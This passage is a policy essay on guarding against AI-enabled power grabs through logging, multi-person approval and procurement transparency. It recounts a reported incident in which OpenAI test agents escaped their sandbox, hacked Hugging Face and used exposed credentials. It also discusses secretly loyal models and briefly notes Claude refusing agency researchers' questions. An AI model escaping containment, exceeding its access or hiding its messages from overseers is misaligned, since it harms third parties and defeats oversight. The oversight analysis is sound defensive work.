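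Forethought also advises governments to "coup-proof" any plans for such a project. Congress could do some of that work without endorsing the project, by deciding now who would oversee it and who would have access to its strongest systems. Winter and Bullock observe that in Aschenbrenner's scenario the government would improvise the whole programme at the last minute, when a president could most easily insist on controlling it himself. An unused plan would do very little harm, provided that Congress didn't treat having it as a reason to build the project.

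## Logging the use of powerful AI systems

Congress could find out how officials use the AI systems they buy if it required tamper-resistant logs of who used each system, for what purpose and under whose authority. How much a log helps depends on what it contains, who holds copies and whether anyone reads them.

### What a useful log contains

Suppose an official at the tax service tells an AI agent to collect the tax returns of everyone who gave money to an opposition candidate. A useful log would have six kinds of entry.

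| Entry | In this example | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| User | The official's name, confirmed by her own login | Who gave the instruction |
| Role | Analyst in the fraud unit | Whether her job includes such work |
| Request | The text of the instruction | Whether the purpose was lawful |
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the model | Whether the agency had tested and approved this model |
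| Tools and data | The tax database, 4,000 returns, a file sent to another office | What the agent did and where the results went |
| Authority claimed | An order from a named superior | Whether the superior gave the order and had the right to |

The last entry matters most in a power grab. Without it, investigators might find the analyst but never learn who gave her the order.

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file changes the code. Forethought recommends that AI companies take a fingerprint of each model as soon as they finish training it, and keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If the fingerprint in the log doesn't match these copies, somebody has altered the model or used a different one.

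Agents need more detailed logs than chatbots, because one instruction can lead to thousands of actions. In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes that federal agencies log every action of any agent that can do more than read and advise. The log should connect each action to a particular agent and to the person who started it, which is impossible if many agents share a login.

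### Copies, tampering and review

Fingerprints can also protect the log itself. The system computes a new fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

H is a standard mathematical function that computes each entry's fingerprint from its text and the previous fingerprint. Changing even one letter gives a completely different result, so someone who rewrites entry 500 changes the fingerprint of every later entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so an outside body has to receive the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour. It can then prove that somebody rewrote the log without holding the text itself.

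This method can't reveal uses of the system that nobody logged. To find them, auditors would have to compare the log with records that other people keep, such as the tax database's own list of who opened which file. They could also check computing time. If a data centre billed an agency for 10,000 hours and the log accounts for 7,000, the agency should have to explain the other 3,000.

The reviewers should include people the user's superiors can't fire. An agency's own auditors understand its work best, but they answer to its head, and a president can remove most of the officials above them. Congress could give a second set of reviewers access through the Government Accountability Office, which works for the legislature.

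### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face intrusion

Logs can deter misuse, because people behave differently if they expect a reviewer to see what they did. They can also help reviewers detect misuse early enough to stop it, and help investigators reconstruct events afterwards. A log that is good for one of these purposes may be poor for another, as an accident in July 2026 showed.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models when some of its agents got out of their isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, they were trying to solve the test.

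Reconstruction worked fairly well. Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions, as Tsipursky recounts. They established that the agents had reached customer content in only five datasets, and they found no wider effect on the models and software that customers use. OpenAI identified other outside services where the agents had exploited users' exposed credentials. If no power grab ever threatens, the main benefit of logging is that a company or agency can establish what happened in incidents like this one, which had nothing to do with a power grab. It can then repair the right systems and warn the right people instead of assuming the worst.

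OpenAI had warning signs weeks before it discovered the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking tests, but they advised that the tests could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they took a compromised system offline, but testing resumed two days later. On 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover the break-in. OpenAI says that its incident responders had not grasped the significance of messages the agents were leaving for each other, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The company had enough information to worry, and more logging would not have helped much unless someone with authority had acted on it.

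*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) points out that finding no sign of bulk copying in the logs that investigators reviewed doesn't prove that nothing left the system. Whoever holds the logs can also decide how much others see. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both early alerts fell outside that period. OpenAI described them in its own report, but a company with something to hide might not have.

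### Logs against a power grab

Forethought wants AI companies to log how people use their systems and review the logs later, in addition to training the systems to refuse harmful requests. A system may not detect a plot from a single conversation, because lobbying is legal and people look for software flaws to repair them as well as to exploit them. A reviewer who knows the user's role and can see months of requests can more easily notice when someone is searching for flaws in systems that it isn't his job to protect.

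Forethought also recommends logging all access to models that lack the usual restrictions, and checking the company's internal AI use for attempts to insert secret loyalties. This could help even if nobody knew how to detect a loyalty by testing the finished model, because the log might still contain the instructions for inserting it. Outside overseers, including legislators from all major parties, would learn who was using the most powerful systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. The public would get a redacted version.

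Logs are most useful against a gradual takeover. A president who used AI to investigate thousands of opponents would generate thousands of entries over months, while courts and journalists could still respond. Logs are much less useful against a military coup. If a general gave one order to a robot army, reviewers might read it only after the robots had taken the capital. The record could help convict him if the coup failed, which might deter him, but it would be of little use if the coup succeeded.

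The number of entries also affects how reviewers should work. At one minute each, reading 17,600 actions would take one person more than seven working weeks. Reviewers could read a random 2 per cent instead. If a plot produced 50 entries that a reviewer would recognise as misuse, the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − 0.98^50 = 64 per cent

If misuse produced only one log entry, a random 2 per cent sample would have a 2 per cent chance of including it. People should therefore review every entry about certain actions, such as commands to weapons or searches for politicians, and sample the rest. AI could help sort the entries, but a model with a secret loyalty might overlook the ones that mattered, so reviewers should use a model from a different company.

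### Evidence from Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on what audits add to ordinary record-keeping, conducted in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Some villages, chosen at random, learned in advance that the agency would certainly audit theirs.

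To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken compared their estimates with what the villages claimed to have spent. Making an audit certain reduced the missing money by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent of spending. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

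Villages in both groups had to account for their spending, so the difference came from the near certainty that an outsider would check the accounts. Olken assigned the audits at random, which makes this strong evidence for deterrence. But most of the theft continued, and some of the corruption shifted to nepotism, with project leaders in audited villages giving more jobs to relatives. The auditors also came from the national government and couldn't be dismissed by a village head, whereas officials who could dismiss their auditors would have less to fear from an audit.

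### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI's use of foreign surveillance data more closely resembles a president using AI against opponents. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. This data includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name or telephone number.

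The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how the FBI's rules on recording reasons for searches changed. In 2018, the court that supervises the programme found that the FBI had repeatedly made improper searches and kept inadequate records of its reasons. Three other agencies with access to the data already required staff to explain their searches in writing. The FBI introduced a similar requirement in 2019, but its staff could choose a reason from a menu.

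Serious violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 Justice Department reviewers found that FBI staff had improperly searched for people arrested during protests, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court doubted that choosing from a menu counted as a written statement of facts. That autumn the FBI began requiring staff to write out the facts behind each search for an American. It also stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, and from 2023 it imposed escalating penalties for repeated careless searches.

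The Record's *New data shows increase FBI searches on Americans* gives the yearly number of searches for Americans' information.

| Year | Searches | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |

Better records don't account for the whole decline. Many earlier searches had included the data only because the software did so by default, and the FBI also began requiring lawyers to approve large batches. Some of the decline may be harmful. Several officials told the Inspector General they were very concerned that staff were now failing to make searches they should make and might miss a threat.

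The number of violations is a better measure than the number of searches. In 2024 Congress required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labels as concerning an American. The Inspector General examined the first year under that law and found that improper searches had fallen substantially, but did not conclude that the improvement would last. Most of the remaining improper searches were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. PCLOB, the federal privacy and civil liberties board, judged that the FBI's auditing had become more thorough.

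The government puts compliance at 98.9 per cent in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). That figure covers only searches that the FBI itself marked as concerning Americans and that the Justice Department reviewed. In 2021 FBI staff mislabelled more than 60,000 searches, and in over 90 per cent of those cases they failed to mark a search as concerning an American. Such errors became less common, but staff could still keep a search out of the audit by deliberately not marking it. Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot verify the compliance record because the bodies that should check it no longer function.

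The reviewers have become weaker. The FBI's internal audit office has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and lose its senior post, and its head resigned the next month. The Record reports that the number of searches rose again in 2025. According to a speech in the Congressional Record, searches concerning politicians, journalists and religious leaders increased sharply that year. Such an increase doesn't prove abuse, but an independent reviewer should have to explain it to Congress.

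The FBI's experience supports logging when someone reads the log and can impose penalties. It is weaker evidence than Olken's, because the FBI changed several rules at once and had no comparison group. It shows that reviewers inside the government can find and report politically sensitive searches. It is less certain that they would keep doing so under a president who wanted those searches.

### The rules now in force

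Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the programme continues. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that the law lets agencies keep collecting until the court's latest yearly approval runs out on 17 March 2027. The court approves the search rules along with the collection, so the rules presumably remain in force too. One rule requires the FBI to record each search term that identifies an American, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

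In April, the House passed a renewal of Section 702 that would run until 2029. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the bill would require the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to review every FBI search for an American's information each month, and would make it a crime to knowingly break the search rules. In June, the Senate refused to take up the bill. Negotiators are now under pressure to put a renewal into the same defence bill that may contain limits on military AI. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose a renewal this year without major reforms, and have long sought to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching for an American's information.

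Monthly reviews would be quicker than the current legal deadline but no more independent. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that President Trump chose a loyalist mortgage official, Bill Pulte, to run ODNI briefly this year. A president who planned to misuse the searches could appoint a similar loyalist to review them.

The European Union's AI Act already contains a broader logging duty than the one on military targeting in the Senate's draft defence bill. High-risk systems, which include many that police forces and welfare offices use, must be able to record events automatically, and the organisations that supply or use them must keep the logs for at least six months. This duty was to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports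 that the Union has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Even when it applies, the European duty will leave gaps. It doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. For most systems, it doesn't require the log to state on whose authority the user acted, and it doesn't require an outside body to hold a copy. The Act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that these may not cover the internal model that did most of the hacking in July.

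### What logging costs

Logs can invade the privacy of the people officials ask about. If an agent reads a citizen's medical file and the log copies the contents, two systems hold the file. The log should instead record which file the agent opened and when. Officials' requests are also valuable to hackers and foreign spies, so one central store for the whole government would be a mistake. Agencies could hold their own logs and delete them after a fixed period, while the outside body held only fingerprints of them.

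The effect on staff worries me less in ordinary times than during a crisis.

An official who doubts that an order is lawful might ask an AI system about it, or ask how to contact an inspector general. If her superiors can read the log, they can see who is likely to refuse. That would help a president plotting a power grab choose whom to dismiss before he acted. Other staff would stop asking, or would use their personal accounts, as Dean Ball saw young officials do to avoid freedom of information requests. Congress could reduce the problem by keeping questions about law and whistleblowing out of the log unless the system also takes some action.

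Classified uses need a different arrangement because neither the public nor most members of Congress can see the log entries. Cleared reviewers from both parties could read them, and the agency could publish the number of entries and violations. Secrecy would still make it easier for an agency to withhold the entries that mattered most.

The worst arrangement is to give control of the log to the person it should restrain. A president who alone could read every official's requests could use the log for surveillance, and it would not restrain a president who could also switch it off.

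### Which design passes the test

An executive-held log of every conversation federal employees have with AI is not a no-regret measure. Most of the entries would be useless, and the log would give the executive, a likely abuser, new power over the civil service.

A narrower design that covers AI systems able to spend public money, change official records, search personal data or control weapons does much better. Each agency would hold its own log, send fingerprints of the log to an outside body and delete old entries on a schedule. Reviewers who work for Congress could read the log without the agency's permission. The agency's leaders could read individual entries only for a stated reason, which the log would also record.

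This design is probably worth having even without any threat of a power grab, because agencies need such records to investigate faults and intrusions. It also lowers the risk of a power grab somewhat, mostly by exposing gradual abuses. Congress could easily drop an entry that proved useless or shorten the time agencies keep the logs, though it couldn't undo a leak. The design gives likely abusers very little new power as long as the limits on reading the logs hold. The narrow design is therefore probably a no-regret measure for civilian agencies.

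For military and intelligence agencies, logging is closer to low-regret. Cleared reviewers and secure storage cost more, and logging adds less benefit in peacetime because the agencies already keep some records. Both judgments depend on paying for enough reviewers. If Congress can afford only a few, it should start with the systems that search personal data or control weapons, and add others as the reviewers catch up.

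## Requiring several people to authorize high-stakes uses

Reviewers may read a log too late to stop a military coup. Multi-party authorization works earlier, because an order can't take effect until two or more people approve it. It would also restore some of the dependence on other people that AI could remove.

### Actions that nobody should take alone

Joint approval makes most sense for rare actions that give one person a lot of power, such as changing a model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and on written instructions from its developer or the agency using it. Someone who could change either without anyone else's approval could turn the model to his own purposes. Forethought wants several people to review all the code that goes into a model, and different teams to control different stages of the work, even once AI could do all of it. An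 AI research assistant could also refuse work that might serve either a safety test or a plot to seize power until several people had approved it. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need more approvals.

AI companies may also have versions of a model without its usual restrictions, for example to test for dangerous abilities. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve the use of these versions, or not making them at all. Either rule is hard to apply because researchers often fine-tune models (train them a little further), and any fine-tuning could remove the restrictions. Requiring several people to approve every fine-tuning run would slow down a lot of harmless research.

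Giving an AI agent wide access is a similar decision. In FedScoop, Tsipursky proposes three levels of authority for federal agents. At the lowest, an AI system can only read and advise. At the next, it can take reversible actions in a confined setting. At the highest, it can run code on live systems, reach sensitive networks or alter important records. He would require contracting officers and chief information officers to approve each increase in authority, and every system to come with a statement of what it can do without human approval.

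Forethought offers two designs for controlling autonomous weapons. Different officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group could act as a single unit, but only after several people had approved its orders. Bigger changes to its objective could require approval from more people, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

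### How many approvers

Suppose that each approver has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to pass a plotter's request, and that honest approvers always refuse one. If two people must both approve, a bad request passes 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If any three of five are enough, it passes when three, four or five of them are corrupt:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8 per cent

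The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four people from five.

Legitimate requests can also fail when approvers are ill or travelling. If each approver is available 90 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of legitimate requests pass when two of two must approve, and 99.1 per cent pass when three of five must. Corrupt approvers might also refuse a legitimate request, such as an order to defend Congress against a coup. The last column gives the chance that enough approvers are corrupt to block such a request.

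| Approvals needed | Bad request passes | Legitimate request finds enough approvers | Corrupt approvers can block a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Two of two | 4% | 81% | 36% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 91.9% | 26% |

Four-of-five approval is better than two-of-two in every column, but it requires three more people. Four-of-five suits changes to a model, which can usually wait a day. Three-of-five is safer for an order to resist a coup, because two approvers who are friends of the plotter can't block it.

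These figures assume that the approvers judge independently. If one leader picks them all and they always decide the same way, the risk of approving a bad request stays at 20 per cent however many signatures the rule requires. It could even rise, because a leader planning a power grab will look for approvers who will agree to it. Even a 50 per cent chance that the approvers all decide the same way lets a bad request past a four-of-five panel 10.3 per cent of the time, and adding approvers cannot bring that below 10 per cent. Congress would do better to have different institutions appoint the approvers.

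A plotter may also take a refused request to a new pair of approvers. If each pair has a 4 per cent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one of 20 pairs does is 1 − 0.96^20 = 56 per cent. A refusal should therefore apply to later requests for the same thing and go into the log that outside reviewers read.

### Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle

Anti-corruption advisers call joint approval the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora 2011) tested it on 192 people in Munich. One participant, as briber, could send money to an official, who could keep it and then, at a small cost to herself, do the briber a favour. The favour harmed the public more than it benefited the two of them. In some groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute.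 If that didn't settle it, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

With one official, 25 per cent of possible deals went through. With two, the share rose to 47 per cent when each received as much as a single official would have, and to 42 per cent when they split the bribe. If the two had judged independently, it should have fallen to about 6 per cent. When they disagreed at first, the corrupt partner prevailed in 73 per cent of cases with full bribes and 53 per cent with split ones. Only about one message in eight mentioned the harm to others, while more than half were about how to keep receiving bribes.

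Even if the officials' first votes had been final, 24 and 22 per cent of deals would have gone through, almost as many as with one official. The same two people worked together for all ten rounds, so they may have settled on a common policy early, which is a reason to rotate approvers.

Conversation may cause much of the problem. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) compared pairs of officials who could chat with pairs who couldn't. Without chat, officials individually accepted 50 per cent of the bribes, and both members of a pair accepted 25 per cent, as they would if they decided independently. With chat, the individual rate was 52 per cent, but both members accepted 41 per cent, because talking helped them to agree. The 177 participants played for snacks, so the result deserves less weight than the others.

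In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two people on the briber's side had to agree before they could pay a bribe. Horten notes that they couldn't communicate. The rule made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's participants also played repeatedly, so repetition alone can't explain why his pairs were more corrupt.

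Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring at least two people to approve a decision significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome of a bribe less certain. But a go-between who knew the lowest bribe an official would take cancelled the benefit. A president's chief of staff could act as such a go-between by sounding out the approvers in advance.

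In the largest test of pairs, *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) recruited over 860 students and finance professionals. Some of them decided how much money to take from 16 other people, and they took about as much in pairs as they did alone. The pairs had to agree on an amount by chat, and the more honest partner had no veto.

None of these experiments closely resembles a coup. A general who approves treason risks prison, which Schikora's officials did not, but he also risks his career if he refuses. The arithmetic still needs correcting because it counts a second signature as an independent check, which it isn't when the two signers can talk privately and both gain from approving.

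An outsider with the power to report wrongdoing seems more reliable. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. Congress could require approvers to vote separately and in writing before discussing a request, and to send a copy of each request to a reviewer in another branch of government.

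### The president and the nuclear two-person rule

The armed forces have long required joint approval for handling nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon. Both people must have passed a reliability programme and know the task well enough to notice a wrong step promptly. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, missile silos enforce the rule physically by requiring two keys for launch, placed too far apart for one person to turn both.

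The president, who gives the order, is under no such rule. A Department of Defense instruction calls the president the "sole authority" for the use of American nuclear weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that he doesn't need the agreement of his military advisers or Congress. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications, but the chairman is outside the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service (2021), citing a former commander of the nuclear forces, noted that officers have to obey only legal orders, so one of them might refuse.

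In January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how to prevent "an unhinged president" from ordering a nuclear strike. Congress had no power to interfere, according to AFP's *US president has sole power to launch nuclear strike* (2021).

In nuclear command, the president has sole authority so that the weapons can be used in a crisis, and the two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone else from using them without permission. The usual defence of sole authority is that a president under missile attack might have only minutes to respond. Few decisions about AI have to be made that quickly, and rewriting a model's weights can wait longer than a few minutes.

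Autonomous weapons would make sole authority more dangerous. A president who orders a nuclear launch still depends on crews to turn the keys. If weapons carried out his orders directly, nobody could refuse unless the law required another person's approval.

Joint approval can bind a president only if he can't choose or dismiss the approvers and can't give the same order by another route. Judges and members of Congress are harder for him to replace than generals, which is why Forethought's court veto is attractive. Forethought also wants contracts that let both the AI company and the government veto especially dangerous deployments. A company's veto might restrain a president, but it would also give executives, who are among the most likely plotters, a say over national defence. However, they could use the veto only to stop an action, not to command the weapons.

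It is also unclear whether Congress may impose such a rule on a commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and says this authority rests largely on tradition. But people often cite the Constitution as its legal basis, and the Federation's *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* describes Congress's power to limit it as unresolved. A president could challenge a rule on AI weapons in court on the same constitutional grounds.

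The head of an AI company is easier to constrain than a president, because he can't claim to be commander in chief. Congress can require him to get approval from people he doesn't employ, and prosecutors can charge him if he evades that requirement. Joint approval should therefore do more to prevent a company from inserting secret loyalties into its AI systems than to prevent an executive coup.

### Delay, deadlock and unread requests

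Approvers who are short of time may sign without reading. Suppose that one in five approvers is corrupt, and that honest approvers read only half of the requests and pass the rest unread. Each approver then has a 60 per cent chance of passing a bad request. Two-of-two approval lets through 36 per cent of bad requests, and three-of-five lets through 68 per cent. If honest approvers read everything, a single approver would let through only 20 per cent.

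Colleagues may reward an approver who doesn't look closely. In an experiment by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), people could cheat when reporting their own performance, and a leader could check the reports. Participants rated leaders who checked less often as more moral and trustworthy. In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, Lambsdorff gives the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision, as an example of an anti-corruption practice that can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

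The best remedy is to ask for few approvals. People can't approve thousands of agent actions, so they should approve the authority an agent receives and have a log record what it does. If a department widened its agents' access 200 times a year, and five people spent half an hour on each request, the approvals would take 500 hours, about a quarter of one employee's working year. Outside reviewers could also submit occasional fake requests that no careful approver would pass, and count how many are approved.

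Tiered thresholds reduce delay in the same way. An agency might need one signature to give an AI agent reversible powers, two to give it access to personal data, and four out of five to change a model. For weapons, several people could approve an objective in advance, such as defending a port for 48 hours, and one commander could then direct the weapons within those limits. Orders to use these weapons at home should need the most signatures, because a coup would happen there. Forethought raises the stricter possibility of never letting fully autonomous weapons fire on a country's own citizens.

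Deadlock is more likely if the approvers belong to rival parties, since one may withhold approval to win a concession on something else. Requiring a majority instead of unanimity makes this tactic harder, and deputies can stand in for approvers who are away.

Any such rule also needs an exception for emergencies. The Air Force lets people break the two-person rule if an emergency immediately threatens the safety of staff or the security of a weapon, though war plan exercises don't count. An exception for AI could let one person reduce a system's power but never extend it. For example, an engineer who finds AI agents breaking into another company should be able to cut off their access without waiting for a second person to approve.

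Switching weapons off can be dangerous, though. Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that humans control. If one general held the switch for the whole army, he could disable every unit that might resist him, and Davidson thinks a small loyal force is enough to seize power if the rest of the army does nothing. Each officer should therefore be able to switch off only the weapons under her own command, and shutting down many units should require approval from several people.

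Congress could also let one person extend a system's power in an emergency, provided that the permission expired within a day and outsiders reviewed it afterwards. This would be reasonable for an agent that needed a database overnight to stop a fraud, but reckless for an order to occupy the capital, because whoever gave the order might dismiss the reviewers before they could review it. For weapons, it is safer to keep enough approvers on call at all times.

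### Which approvals are worth requiring

Requiring joint approval to change models, use them without restrictions or give agents wide access probably passes the four-part test. It would be worth having even if nobody planned a power grab, because a second reader can catch mistakes and a thief with one employee's password couldn't alter a model. It lowers the risk of a secret loyalty, and Congress could easily drop a category that caused too much delay. The approvers gain only a veto. The measure is therefore probably no-regret for a short list of decisions, as long as the leader doesn't choose the approvers. A panel of loyalists would be worse than no panel, because their signatures would make an unlawful order look legitimate.

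Requiring joint approval to use large groups of autonomous weapons is low-regret at best, because the armed forces would have to keep approvers on duty at all hours and a slow decision in a war could get people killed. The requirement could protect considerably against a power grab by a general, but its protection against a president depends on approvers he can't remove and on what the courts allow. Congress should still set the rule before the armed forces rely on such weapons, so that engineers can build the requirement into them, as they built the two-key system into missile silos.

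## Making government purchases of AI visible

Engineers will build a joint-approval rule into a weapon only if the buyer asks for it, and governments make such requests in contracts. An AI contract determines which company's systems an agency depends on, what officials may do with them, and who can alter them after delivery. Procurement transparency would let the public, or at least overseers with security clearances, read those terms in time to object.

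### What a contract settles

Anyone who read the specification for the robots in Forethought's military example could have noticed that it had no rule for conflicts between the law and the head of state. Congress could then have demanded such a rule before the robots arrived.

Control over updates matters as much as the original design, because the supplier's chief executive or the president could use an update to make a model loyal to himself.

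It's less obvious how many suppliers a government should have. Suppose that each supplier's model has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. An army that buys everything from one company then has a 5 per cent chance that all its systems are compromised. If it buys equal shares from four companies, the chance that more than half its systems are compromised falls to 0.05 per cent. But the chance that at least a quarter are compromised rises to

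1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5 per cent

Davidson thinks a power grab could succeed if just a tenth of a force were loyal to the people attempting it. If so, buying AI systems from four suppliers is more dangerous than buying from one, because any of the four could provide that tenth, unless the uncompromised systems would resist.

Dependence on one supplier also does more ordinary kinds of harm. An agency that can't move its data and working methods to a rival product has to accept whatever price and terms the supplier offers when the contract ends. A company that supplies most of the government's AI could also threaten to withdraw it during a crisis.

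### What the public could see

Much of this information could be public, but only legislators, auditors or courts should see the parts that would help a foreign army or a thief.

| Subject | Public | Cleared overseers only |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, price and length of contract | All civilian and most military purchases | Purchases whose existence is secret |
| Permitted uses | The exact wording, and who can waive it | Waivers for classified operations |
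| Power to alter the system | Which office or company has it | Names and security arrangements |
| Dependence | Each supplier's share of an agency's AI spending | Which weapons would stop working without a supplier |
| Testing | Who tested the system, with a summary | Full results, including unrepaired flaws |
| Exclusion of a supplier | The decision and its legal grounds | Classified evidence |

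The exact wording of permitted uses matters because a summary can omit important definitions and exceptions. A ban on "mass surveillance" may restrict little if the contract lets the agency define surveillance or lets one official waive the ban.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over the wording of usage terms. The department had begun using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance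 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Arms Control Association reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require all its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use". The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

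Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a national security system. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the department on the designation under that law. She found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy and issued a permanent injunction. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one.

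Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At that point the court had not decided, and the exclusion remained in force.

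### Who should decide what a model may do

The government's best argument is about reliability. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found this concern reasonable and held that the law can apply to a supplier that has no hostile motive.

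The government also has a democratic argument on its side, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company. A supplier that could disable the army's AI would have some of the power that, in Forethought's account, makes company executives likely plotters.

Anthropic answered that the law was aimed at hostile foreign actors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and response the law requires. The majority agreed that the department had not followed the procedure but called the error harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the department had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson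 dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

Both sides have identified a real route to a power grab. The department is right that a supplier should not have the final say on defence, but it could have bought from another company without barring its contractors from using Claude in defence work. Anthropic's two limits covered surveillance of citizens and weapons that kill without human control, which are among the uses of AI that would most help a president entrench himself. The ruling makes it riskier for any supplier to insist on such limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its requirements.

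### What earlier disclosure would have changed

If the department had been required to publish its proposed terms in September 2025, Congress would have learned of the disagreement while it was still working on the annual defence bill, and contractors could have started checking which of their products relied on Claude. Instead, the department and Anthropic argued for about five months before a three-day deadline.

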